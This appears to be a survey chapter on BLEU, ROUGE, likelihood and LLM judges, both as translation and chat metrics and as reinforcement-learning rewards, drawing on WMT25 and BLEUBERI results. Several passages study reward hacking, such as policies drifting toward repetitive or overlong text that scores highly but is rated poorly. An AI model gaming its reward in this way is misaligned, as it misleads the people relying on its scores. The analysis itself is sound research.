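Machine translation has the longest record of comparing automatic scores with human ratings. Every year the translation conference WMT runs a shared task in which teams submit scores and the organisers make this comparison. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 language pairs with about 20 translation systems each. For most pairs, raters marked the errors in a translation and then scored it from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect).

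The organisers measure agreement in two ways. For whole systems, they average over many passages and check whether a score and the raters favour the same system, and with similar confidence. For single passages, they take two translations of the same source text and check whether the score and the raters order them the same way. These are some of the averages for the 14 language pairs with reference translations:

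| Score | What it reads | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted to grade | Source, translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, built on OpenAI's o3 | Source, translation, reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| chrF, which matches runs of characters | Translation, reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Translation, reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET22, trained on human ratings | Source, translation, reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
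| Control | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Control | Source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |
| UvA-MT, a model's likelihood | Source, translation | 0.466 | 0.464 |

BLEU is fairly good at comparing whole systems. In the organisers' simple count of agreements, BLEU matched the raters' choice of the better system in 77% of pairs, compared with 85% for GPT-4.1. However, two systems must be 3.0 BLEU points apart before one can be 80% confident that raters will find a significant difference. Chang and colleagues also found that BLEU agrees fairly well with chat users' preferences.

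BLEU's lead over COMET22 was a surprise because learned metrics had done better in recent years. The organisers of the 2022 round had used the title of their findings to urge researchers to stop using BLEU. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain the reversal, but they note that the 2025 source texts were deliberately difficult and longer than before, and that the task covered more languages.

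Word matching probably hasn't made a lasting return. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, gives results for eight translation directions from the 2026 round, where evaluators built on large language models clearly outperformed chrF, COMET22 and a later learned metric, xCOMET. The best reached an agreement of 0.924 on whole systems, although the 2026 organisers calculated agreement somewhat differently.

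### Whole systems and single passages

A reward has to score individual outputs, and GRPO and RLOO compare outputs for the same prompt, so the single-passage column is the relevant one. All the scores do poorly there. The source-only control gives every translation of a passage the same score and so counts every pair as a tie, which means its 0.193 is roughly the share of pairs that the raters tied. Random guessing would get half of the remaining pairs right, or about 0.40 overall. BLEU's 0.543 is better than that, but only 0.05 above the control that works from the translation alone. GPT-4.1, the most accurate at comparing whole systems, does slightly worse than that control.

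A metric can judge single passages poorly and still compare systems well, because averaging over many passages reduces random variation. Suppose system A is better than system B, and the metric's average difference between them is one fifth of the standard deviation of that difference across passages. The metric then scores A higher on 58% of single passages, but its average over 100 passages is higher for A 98% of the time.

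Each reinforcement learning update also averages over many outputs, so random errors in the reward slow training more than they misdirect it. Errors that always point the same way do not cancel. BLEU makes such errors whenever a good translation uses different words from the reference. Its agreement on whole systems was 0.151 lower for language pairs with poor references than for those with excellent ones. Several judges that use no reference did better on the pairs with poor references.

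Lavie and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify catastrophic translations, those that raters scored below 10. Some systems had written in the wrong language, dialect or script, for example Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. They measured performance with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. On English–Serbian, BLEU reached 18% and a second human rater reached 86%. UvA-MT, which uses only the average likelihood of the translation's tokens, reached 69% despite ranking near the bottom overall. It beat BLEU on five of the six language pairs in this test, though mostly by a small margin. Likelihood may be better at detecting very bad text than at ranking acceptable text.

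### The most probable translation is often empty

A reward's usefulness also depends on the quality of the outputs it scores highest. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) examined these outputs for likelihood in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Translation systems usually choose their output by beam search, which builds translations token by token and keeps only the few most probable partial ones at each step, so it can miss the most probable complete translation. Stahlberg and Byrne found that translation with an exact search. Adding tokens can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

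They used this search to translate 2,169 English sentences with a standard English–German model. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and almost always empty for those longer than 40 tokens. The most probable translations scored 2.1 BLEU, compared with 30.3 for beam search, which kept ten partial translations at a time. Beam search did better because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

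A recurrent network had the same problem, with 47.7% of its translations empty, while a larger and stronger version of the main model left 25.8% empty. These are small systems from around 2018, much weaker than current ones. Still, a policy that perfectly maximised likelihood under the main model would leave half of these sentences untranslated.

Dividing the log-likelihood by the length of the translation helps considerably. On the 48.3% of sentences for which the slower searches finished, it raised the BLEU of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4. Ordinary beam search scored 37.0 on the same sentences without any correction. Banning very short outputs worked less well. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, many were only 30% to 50% of its length.

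### Quality rises with likelihood and then falls

In open-ended writing, the usual failure is repetition. Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that GPT-2 falls into loops when beam search is used to find its most probable continuation. They proposed nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) recounts that nucleus sampling produced better text than beam search, even though the model gave that text a lower probability.

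Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how human quality ratings vary with likelihood. They used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and chose 100 continuations with widely varying likelihoods. A pool of 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale. Average quality rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell. For a continuation of 30 tokens, the length used in their main experiments, that peak corresponds to an average probability of about 0.14 per token.

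Their examples show repetitive text on one side of the curve's peak and garbled text on the other. After a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a sensible continuation had a log-likelihood of −74, while one that soon began to copy the prompt word for word had −14. After a different prompt, a string of garbled names had −229. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because each plotted point averages only five texts.

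Zhang and colleagues tried to exploit the rising part of the curve with a sampling method that favoured likely texts but rejected any beyond the peak. The method did worse than ordinary token-by-token sampling. Capping the likelihood removes the loops, but likelihood is still not a good guide to quality below the cap.

### Noise in the training data

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfect model would have these failures if its training data contained a little noise of the wrong kind. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a fraction ε of the training examples instead contain one of 10 bad outputs, chosen at random. Each good translation then has probability (1 − ε)/20, and each bad output has probability ε/10. A bad output becomes the most probable one only when ε exceeds 1/3.

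Suppose the task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ good ways to do it. Each has a tiny probability, so a bad output becomes the most probable text once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Sampling from this model would almost never produce the bad output, but a search for the most probable text would always find it. This also explains why Stahlberg and Byrne found more empty translations for long sentences. The number of acceptable translations grows quickly with length, and the probability of an empty one doesn't fall fast enough to compensate.

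Maximising likelihood can also remove noise. If each word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of being misspelled, only about 1 in 38,000 sampled stories has no spelling mistakes. But the most probable story has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. Maximising likelihood therefore works well against errors that vary between samples, but badly against a few errors that recur in the same form, such as an empty answer or a copy of the prompt.

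To see whether larger models had the same problem, Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable response to each of 1,000 prompts under LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. The response was empty for 70.7% of the prompts. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned on data in which every request gets a full answer. Cleaner data seems to help, although Guanaco's most probable response was often a piece of the prompt.

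Excluding the bad outputs can also reveal good ones with high likelihood. When Yoshida and colleagues searched a translation model for the most probable output of a fixed, sufficient length, they nearly always got a fluent and relevant sentence. For LLaMA-7B, they steered beam search with a classifier that predicted whether a response would be good. Human raters preferred the steered output in 55.0% of cases and the output of ordinary beam search in 30.5%. However, they had trained the classifier on a reward model's scores, so this result reflects likelihood combined with a second measure of quality.

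### Likelihood in current models

Newer models write far better text, but the link between likelihood and quality remains uneven. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tested Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks, measuring correctness rather than human ratings. Across different questions, more probable answers were usually correct more often, and this relationship was very strong on the mathematics benchmark MATH500. The main exception was base models on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

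The link between likelihood and correctness mostly disappeared among answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers per prompt and measured the correlation within each prompt. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, with a positive average only on MATH500. A model can be more confident on easy questions than on hard ones without giving higher likelihood to its better answers to a given question. Methods such as GRPO need a reward that separates good answers from bad ones within the same question. The correlation tended to be higher for prompts that the model usually answered correctly, so likelihood is least informative on the prompts it usually gets wrong, where it has the most to learn.

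*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) tested log-likelihood as a measure of correctness by accepting answers above a threshold and comparing these decisions with a language-model judge's. As the threshold rose, accuracy improved quickly up to −2.5, levelled off between −2.5 and −1.0, and then fell. The paper concludes that likelihood is better used to filter out bad answers than maximised. This fits UvA-MT's results on catastrophic translations.

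*Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (Wu, Lei and Monz, 2025) compared likelihood with expert ratings for Tower, a family of language models specialised in translation. On English–German, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.52, and fine-tuning on good translations raised it to 0.54. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters made almost no difference. The correlation covers many source sentences, so some of it may reflect that easy sentences get both confident and good translations.

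They then trained the models so that likelihood tracked quality more closely. For each of 2,009 English sentences, they took 16 translations, scored them with a learned metric, and adjusted the model so that its log-likelihoods correlated with the scores. Human raters compared one adjusted model with its fine-tuned counterpart on 200 English–Chinese translations and preferred the adjusted model 106 times and the other 32 times. The adjusted likelihood also predicted expert ratings better than CometKiwi, a widely used learned metric that does not use a reference translation.

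UvA-MT applied the same idea to another model, Gemma 3, in the 2025 WMT task, where the adjusted likelihood ranked below CometKiwi, possibly because the passages were longer and the range of languages was wider. An adjusted likelihood also reflects the metric used to adjust it, so it is no longer an independent measure of quality.

### Rare outputs

A small invented case shows how a score can agree with raters on existing outputs and still fail as a reward. Suppose a policy writes four kinds of text, and raters judge them from 1 to 5:

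| Text | Probability before training | Score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.300 | 2 | 2 |
| Fair | 0.400 | 3 | 3 |
| Good | 0.295 | 4 | 4 |
| Repetitive | 0.005 | 5 | 1 |

The share of repetitive text matches that of GPT-2 in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, where less than 0.5% of the probability lay beyond the peak. Score and rating have a correlation of 0.94 across all the policy's outputs. A random sample of 100 outputs has a 61% chance of containing no repetitive text, in which case the correlation within the sample is 1.

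Now train the policy on the score with a KL penalty of strength β. The formula for the best policy gives these results:

| β | Share of repetitive text | Average score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5% | 3.01 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 3.57 | 3.46 |
| 0.5 | 9.4% | 3.93 | 3.55 |
| 0.25 | 47% | 4.46 | 2.56 |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 5.00 | 1.01 |

At β = 0.25, the correlation between score and rating is −0.96. The mix of texts has changed, though the score has not, and a good text and a repetitive one are now about equally common.

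A larger sample makes repetitive texts easier to find, but is impractical if they are very rare. Raters would need to read about 600 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing a repetitive text, and about 3 million if such texts were one in a million. At that lower rate, a single pass through the questions in *DeepSeekMath* would yield about nine repetitive texts among about 9 million outputs, even if the policy never changed. Generating many outputs and reading the highest-scoring ones is more efficient, as Cui and colleagues did with their teacher's scores.

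Many developers of translation systems now tune them on learned metrics or use those metrics to choose among candidate translations. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that choose their outputs this way, and that the human ranking will replace it. Lavie and colleagues repeated their comparison using only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned on a metric. COMET22's agreement with raters on whole systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's went from 0.770 to 0.769, so BLEU lost its lead. BLEU's stability is only weak evidence that it would make a safe reward, because, as Lavie and colleagues point out, developers today are unlikely to optimise for it.

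## Training on BLEU and ROUGE, with control experiments

A metric can match human ratings of finished texts and still be a poor reward, so a better test is to train a model on it. Training usually raises the metric, but it is harder to tell why, because a training run also changes the model in ways unrelated to the reward. For example, the model trains on its own output for the first time, and it may concentrate its probability on fewer words. Researchers can separate these effects from the reward's by repeating the run with a reward that carries no information.

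### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues designed MIXER in 2015 to train small recurrent networks directly on BLEU or ROUGE. The network first makes 20 to 25 passes through the data with the ordinary next-token loss. REINFORCE then gradually replaces that loss, starting at the end of the sentence. For five passes, the network writes the last two or three words itself and REINFORCE trains it on them, using a reward that depends on the whole sentence. The next-token loss still covers the earlier words. REINFORCE then covers another two or three words every five passes until it covers the entire sentence. Mixing the two losses without this schedule was not enough to make training work from random initialization.

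The three tasks were writing a headline from the first sentence of a news article, translating subtitles of TED talks from German into English, and captioning photographs. The reward was ROUGE-2 for headlines and BLEU for the other two, and the same metric was the test score. The table also includes the earlier remedy for exposure bias, which feeds the network some of its own words but uses no reward.

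| Task | Next-token training | Own words as input, no reward | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER had the best score on every task. On two of the three, it did so even when it took the most probable word at each step and the other methods used beam search, which was at least ten times slower. But the reward may not account for all of MIXER's gains. In translation, the method without a reward achieved four fifths of MIXER's gain, so most of the improvement there could have come from training on the network's own words. For headlines, that method made the score worse, so the reward may explain more of MIXER's gain.

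Ranzato and colleagues also scored the headlines on the metric that they had not used as the reward:

| Training | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| MIXER with ROUGE-2 as the reward | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| MIXER with BLEU as the reward | 15.1 | 9.32 |

Training on BLEU improved both BLEU and ROUGE-2, while training on ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU by more than a quarter. A likely reason is that adding words can raise ROUGE-2 but not lower it, whereas extra words lower BLEU.

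The same pattern appeared ten years later in a much larger model. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared BLEU, three versions of ROUGE and a related metric, METEOR, as rewards for answering questions about recorded speech. Training on each metric gave the best score on that metric, but usually lowered scores on the others, especially BLEU. Training on BLEU gave the best average across all the metrics.

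### The same gain from a constant reward

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether the reward was responsible for such gains. They continued training a German–English translation model with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU score on a test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

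The updates from a constant reward average zero, so they should teach a model nothing, but each individual update still changes the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Nine times out of ten it samples the first word, whose probability rises slightly, and one time in ten it samples the second, which lowers the first word's probability by nine times as much. These changes balance in the long run, but translation training seldom returns to the same context more than a few times. After five samples, the first word's probability has only risen in 59% of such contexts.

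Choshen and colleagues call the result the peakiness effect. Words that were already probable become more probable, whatever their reward. In the run with the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the next-word distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82. A sharper distribution can change the outcome of beam search, which compares the probabilities of longer stretches of text. It would not affect a system that always takes the most probable word, because the same word still ranks first.

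They also simulated the choice of a single word to see how far REINFORCE can promote the right one. The simulation used a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and starting probabilities from a real translation model. The right token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens earned 1, and the rest earned 0. Within 100,000 updates, the right token reached first place only if it had started in second. If it had started below fourth, its probability hardly changed even after a million updates, roughly the number in a real training run. The simulation's step size was about a thousand times larger than is usual in translation.

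The gradient explains why low-ranked tokens are stuck. If a network turns a score θ for each token into a probability π, then the expected reward J changes with a token's score at the rate

∂J/∂θ = π · (r − J)

where r is that token's reward. A token with a probability of 0.001 therefore gets a push only a hundredth as strong as an equally good token with a probability of 0.1, simply because the program samples it less often. In the real translation model, the right token was outside the top three in about half of the contexts where it was not already first. Choshen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning probably helps only when the starting model is nearly correct.

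One possible remedy is to add the reference to the model's sampled outputs, so that the right words always appear in training. Choshen and colleagues note that this can destabilise training, because the reference may be very unlike anything the model would write. In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, adding the reference raised BLEU on speech translation, which the model had already learned, but lowered it on spoken question answering, which was new to the model.

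### Constant rewards in a new domain

A gain of 0.4 BLEU is small enough to have many causes. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison in a setting where the model had more to learn. They used BLEU to train two models on TED talks. One had already trained on the reference translations of those talks, while the other came from a different collection of texts. These are the average BLEU scores over three runs, with a beam search that kept five candidates:

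| Training | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU, five outputs per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | – | 29.38 |

In the new domain, using BLEU as the reward raised the score by up to 4.5 points with REINFORCE (after a small adjustment to the sampling) and 6.7 points with minimum risk training, while the constant reward gave no improvement. Yet the constant reward made the model more peaked than the plain BLEU reward did, increasing the average probability of the top token by 115% compared with 89%. This is good evidence that a more peaked distribution alone does not improve translation.

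Minimum risk training treats the five sampled outputs as if they were the only ones possible, so raising the probability of one lowers the total probability of the other four. In this respect it resembles RLOO and GRPO. Choshen and colleagues proved that it does not maximise the expected reward. In their counterexample, the expected reward is highest when the model's single parameter is 0.25, but the method settles near 0.295. This lowers the expected reward by only about 0.002, and in practice the method did better than REINFORCE.

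In the same comparison, subtracting the running average reward as a baseline added almost two points in the new domain. Choshen and colleagues, by contrast, had found that learning stopped when they subtracted a constant to bring the average reward to zero, and they took this as another sign that the reward was not causing the improvement. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that more correct tokens left the lowest ranks when they used a baseline or sampled unlikely words more often, so low-ranked tokens can move up more easily than the simulation suggested.

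On familiar data, the largest gain was about half a point, similar to the gain in the earlier study, and an effect that small is difficult to attribute to the reward. In the new domain alone, the reward carried information that the model lacked, but minimum risk training still achieved only three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning on the references. All these gains are in BLEU, which the training maximised. Neither study had people compare the translations, although Google had done so for its translation system in 2016.

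### Random rewards in mathematics

GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group, so a constant reward produces no update, and the equivalent control is a random reward. *Checking the Checkers* recounts a 2025 result in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. A researcher who had tested only correct rewards would probably have credited them with the whole improvement.

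The effect was much weaker in Llama and OLMo2 models, which improved little or got worse, and it largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen MATH-500 during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation by training the same Qwen model on newly generated calculation problems. Its performance rose steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random ones and collapsed when the rewards were reversed.

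Contamination may not be the full explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training data did not overlap with Qwen's, and that random rewards combined with clipping mainly change the entropy of the policy, which is close to the peakiness effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens and found that the outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper argues that the instruction alone can bring out useful behaviour that the model already has, which some random updates then reinforce.

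*Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Much of the recent work on BLEU as a reward uses Qwen models, so a rise in scores means little without a random-reward run for comparison.

### BLEU and the preferences of chat users

Chang and colleagues included such a run when they brought BLEU back as a reward for chat models in 2025. They first compared BLEU with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. They chose 900 votes that were not ties and kept the 889 for which they could get a reference from each of nine language models. They then used BLEU to pick the response closer to the reference.

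| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The 77.6% given here for the larger reward model comes from the paper's description of the experiment, but the paper's introduction gives 75.6%. With 889 votes, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, so BLEU with five references is fairly close to the reward models whichever figure is correct.

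The agreement depended heavily on the reference. When a very small model's answers served as references, BLEU did worse than a rule that always picks the longer response. Gemini is a strong model, but its references were about 4.5 times as long as the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, agreement tended to be lower when the difference in length was larger (correlation −0.78). Most n-grams in a very long reference match neither response, which leaves little to distinguish the two.

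Word overlap can also reflect properties that users care about. One request was for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The response with the higher BLEU score had the correct figure of 6.1 billion and labelled the two languages, as the reference did. A combination of BLEU and a reward model matched users' judgments better than either score alone, so the two probably make different mistakes.

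### Training chat models on BLEU

For training, Chang and colleagues started from a pool of 50,000 prompts, most of them related to writing. They had the untrained model answer each one and kept the 5,000 prompts on which its answers had the lowest BLEU. GRPO then sampled eight responses per prompt and made one pass through the data. They call the method BLEUBERI. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same prompts with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, with random rewards and with supervised fine-tuning on the references. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results on four chat benchmarks, and these are the averages:

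| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The random reward barely helped the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the improvement from BLEU was not just a side effect of GRPO. The judge did not use BLEU to score the responses, so its scores are stronger evidence of improvement than a rise in BLEU would be. Training on BLEU worked nearly as well as training on the reward model for two of the three models, but clearly worse for Qwen2.5-3B.

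The advantage over supervised fine-tuning is less convincing. One pass through the data takes 1,250 update steps with GRPO, because each batch holds eight responses to only four prompts. Supervised fine-tuning needs about an eighth as many. When Chang and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning for 1,250 steps, it outperformed training with the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and practically tied with it on Llama. They point out that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair. But both methods learn from the same references, and these results give little reason to think that a model learns more from them through a BLEU reward than through supervised fine-tuning.

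The choice of prompts strongly affected the results. In runs on Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 prompts each, the average score was 45.3 for the prompts with the lowest initial BLEU, 40.7 for random prompts and 33.4 for the easiest ones, slightly below the untrained model. Low initial scores probably mark prompts on which the model did not follow the request at all. For example, when asked to write headlines about bio-energy, the untrained Qwen model produced a programming exercise about fruit baskets, with some Korean in it. BLEU can separate a response like that from a relevant one using any sensible reference, but ranking responses that are all reasonable is harder.

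Rewards that agreed more often with users did not reliably produce better models. The combination of BLEU and the reward model had agreed with users more often than either alone, but training on it gave a score of 43.9, compared with 45.3 for BLEU alone on the same 1,000 prompts. Requiring the model to write out its reasoning before answering lowered the score to 38.6.

### What the BLEU-trained model writes

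A policy might exploit BLEU by stringing together stock phrases from the references, so Chang and colleagues examined the responses in several ways. On the creative writing tasks in one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 after training on BLEU, 67.2 after training on the reward model and 60.4 after one pass of supervised fine-tuning. Training the model to match a single reference had apparently not made it worse at tasks with many good answers.

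They checked facts with VeriScore, which extracts the claims from a response and searches the web for evidence. The BLEU-trained model did better than the other two on two sets of questions and matched the reward-model version on the third. When asked how many Chinese paddlefish are left in the wild, it answered that the species was declared extinct in 2020 and that none remain. VeriScore measures only whether the claims are supported, so a response can score well without answering the question.

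Two of the paper's authors, who had not seen any of the outputs before, also compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written them. One judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. The second rater therefore preferred the reward model's version in the remaining 47.5%, which is more often than they preferred the BLEU version if more than 5% of their verdicts were ties. The two raters agreed only moderately. The comparison makes severe reward hacking unlikely, but it is too small to establish that the two models are equally good.

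Training also produced stock openings that the reward does not explain. The BLEU-trained Qwen models began 27.1% (7B) and 51.6% (3B) of their responses with "Certainly!", a word that appears in fewer than 1% of the references. The versions trained on the reward model often began with "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency in the original Qwen models. An extra word at the start barely lowers BLEU, so the reward does little to discourage it.

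### A second trial of the BLEU reward

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, ran BLEU against other rewards while developing one of their own. They used the same two Qwen base models, 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and references written by GPT-4o-mini. These are the averages on five benchmarks. Chang and colleagues used only two of them, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, so the numbers are comparable only within this table:

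| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| Random reward | 12.6 | 11.0 |
| BLEU reward | 31.6 | 23.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, same prompts | 36.3 | 26.7 |
| Reward model | 37.3 | 28.8 |
| Their keyword reward | 39.8 | 31.1 |

BLEU again did far better than a random reward, but here it did worse than both the reward model and supervised fine-tuning. Some of the difference probably comes from the prompts, since Chang and colleagues had also found that BLEU works less well with random prompts than with difficult ones.

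The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In the first, BLEU produced 89% as much improvement as the reward model on the larger Qwen model and 61% as much on the smaller one. In the second, the figures were 78% and 74%. Both pairs average about three quarters, although the benchmarks differ and the averages combine scores on different scales.

The keyword reward is also a kind of overlap metric. GPT-4o-mini selects the words that carry the main points of a reference, about 15% of the text, and the reward depends on how many of them the response contains in the same order. Short programs also check properties such as length and formatting. Jiang and colleagues had an interest in this reward succeeding, but the result suggests that much of BLEU's weakness comes from counting every word equally. A response that misses the central fact can still receive credit for ordinary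 phrases.

### Overlap rewards for long answers

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, were more negative about overlap metrics. Yapei Chang, the first author of the BLEUBERI paper, was a co-author. They did not test BLEU, but they trained with ROUGE-L and with BERTScore, which compares a language model's internal representations of the words instead of the words themselves. They compared these rewards with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and with PrefBERT, a much smaller model that they had trained on about 19,000 rated answers.

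The prompts called for long answers, and the references averaged 185 words. Many of them were answers from a Reddit forum or the output of an early OpenAI model. The policies were Qwen2.5 models that had already been through instruction training. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5, and four of the authors rated answers to 150 of the prompts without knowing which model had written them. These are the ratings for the 3-billion-parameter policy:

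| Training | GPT-4 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.59 | 1.93 |

GPT-4's scores for the model fell after training on ROUGE-L, and a model half the size fell further, from 3.21 to 2.62. Human raters scored the larger ROUGE-L model slightly above its starting point and only 0.05 below the PrefBERT model, but these differences are too small to mean much with 150 prompts. The PrefBERT model had a clearer lead in the share of answers that people rated 4 or 5: 51%, compared with 42% for the ROUGE-L model and 38% for the starting model.

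The reward model failed more seriously than either overlap metric. Its policy learned to write longer and longer answers, reaching the 1,024-token limit by step 60. The answers averaged 710 words, up from 194 before training. GPT-4 rated them favorably, but human raters ranked the policy second to last. The policy trained on ROUGE-L kept its answers at about their original length, but they became more repetitive and often gave generic definitions instead of what the prompt asked for.

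The ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training, and Li and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak. But GRPO amplifies small differences in reward, so their size alone should not matter. More likely, the differences in ROUGE-L between answers to the same prompt had little to do with quality, and GRPO amplified that noise.

### Strong starting models and good references

The quality of the references may explain much of the disagreement. Supervised fine-tuning on the references is a simple way to test this, because it trains the model to imitate them closely. In the study by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning lowered GPT-4's rating of the model's answers by a full point, so the references were worse than what the model could already write. An overlap reward also pulls the model toward the references, but it did less damage than fine-tuning, presumably because reinforcement learning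 only chooses among answers that the model writes itself.

Supervised fine-tuning and BLEU both helped considerably in the other two chat studies and in the new domain of the translation experiments. This suggests that, roughly, an overlap reward is useful when the references are better than the policy's own output. That would explain some of the optimism about BLEU since 2025, because developers can now get good references cheaply from stronger models. Chang and colleagues paid $237 for Claude's answers to all 50,000 of their prompts. Training a weaker model on BLEU against such references transfers some of the stronger model's ability through the wording of its answers.

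A stronger model does not always supply better references for training, however. On 1,000 difficult prompts, the original references, a mixture of human and machine writing, gave an average of 45.3. References from Claude gave 42.4, those from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B gave 41.9, and those from Gemini gave only 34.6, barely more than no training. Length is again probably the cause of Gemini's low result. Its answers averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512 during training, so it could not match the length of a typical reference. Using five references at once did not help either; the average was 44.2.

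The starting model matters because, as Choshen and colleagues explained in 2019, reinforcement learning can promote only what the policy sometimes writes. A large pre-trained model is far more likely to produce a good response in eight samples than a small translation network was. Chang and colleagues found Llama-3.1-8B too weak to train directly, so they first fine-tuned it on all 50,000 references. The Qwen models didn't need this step and did worse with it. Training on BLEU also raised the larger Qwen model's score by 10.3 points, but the smaller one's by only 3.7.

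Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. No experiment has separated the three, for example by training a current model on BLEU with the algorithm and references of 2015. Any of them could explain why BLEU now works better as a reward than earlier studies found, and so could the difference in task. A base model that has never learned to answer requests has far more to gain from references than a translation model that has already learned from its own.

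### Mathematics and short answers

BLEU still works poorly where a small difference in wording changes whether an answer is right. When Chang and colleagues extended their comparison to 18,219 votes from Chatbot Arena, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code but did badly on mathematics and reasoning. If the reference is "The train takes 12 hours", the wrong answer "The train takes 21 hours" shares four of its five words, while the right answer "It needs half a day" shares none. BLEU's way of splitting text into words also works badly for equations and for languages that do not put spaces between words.

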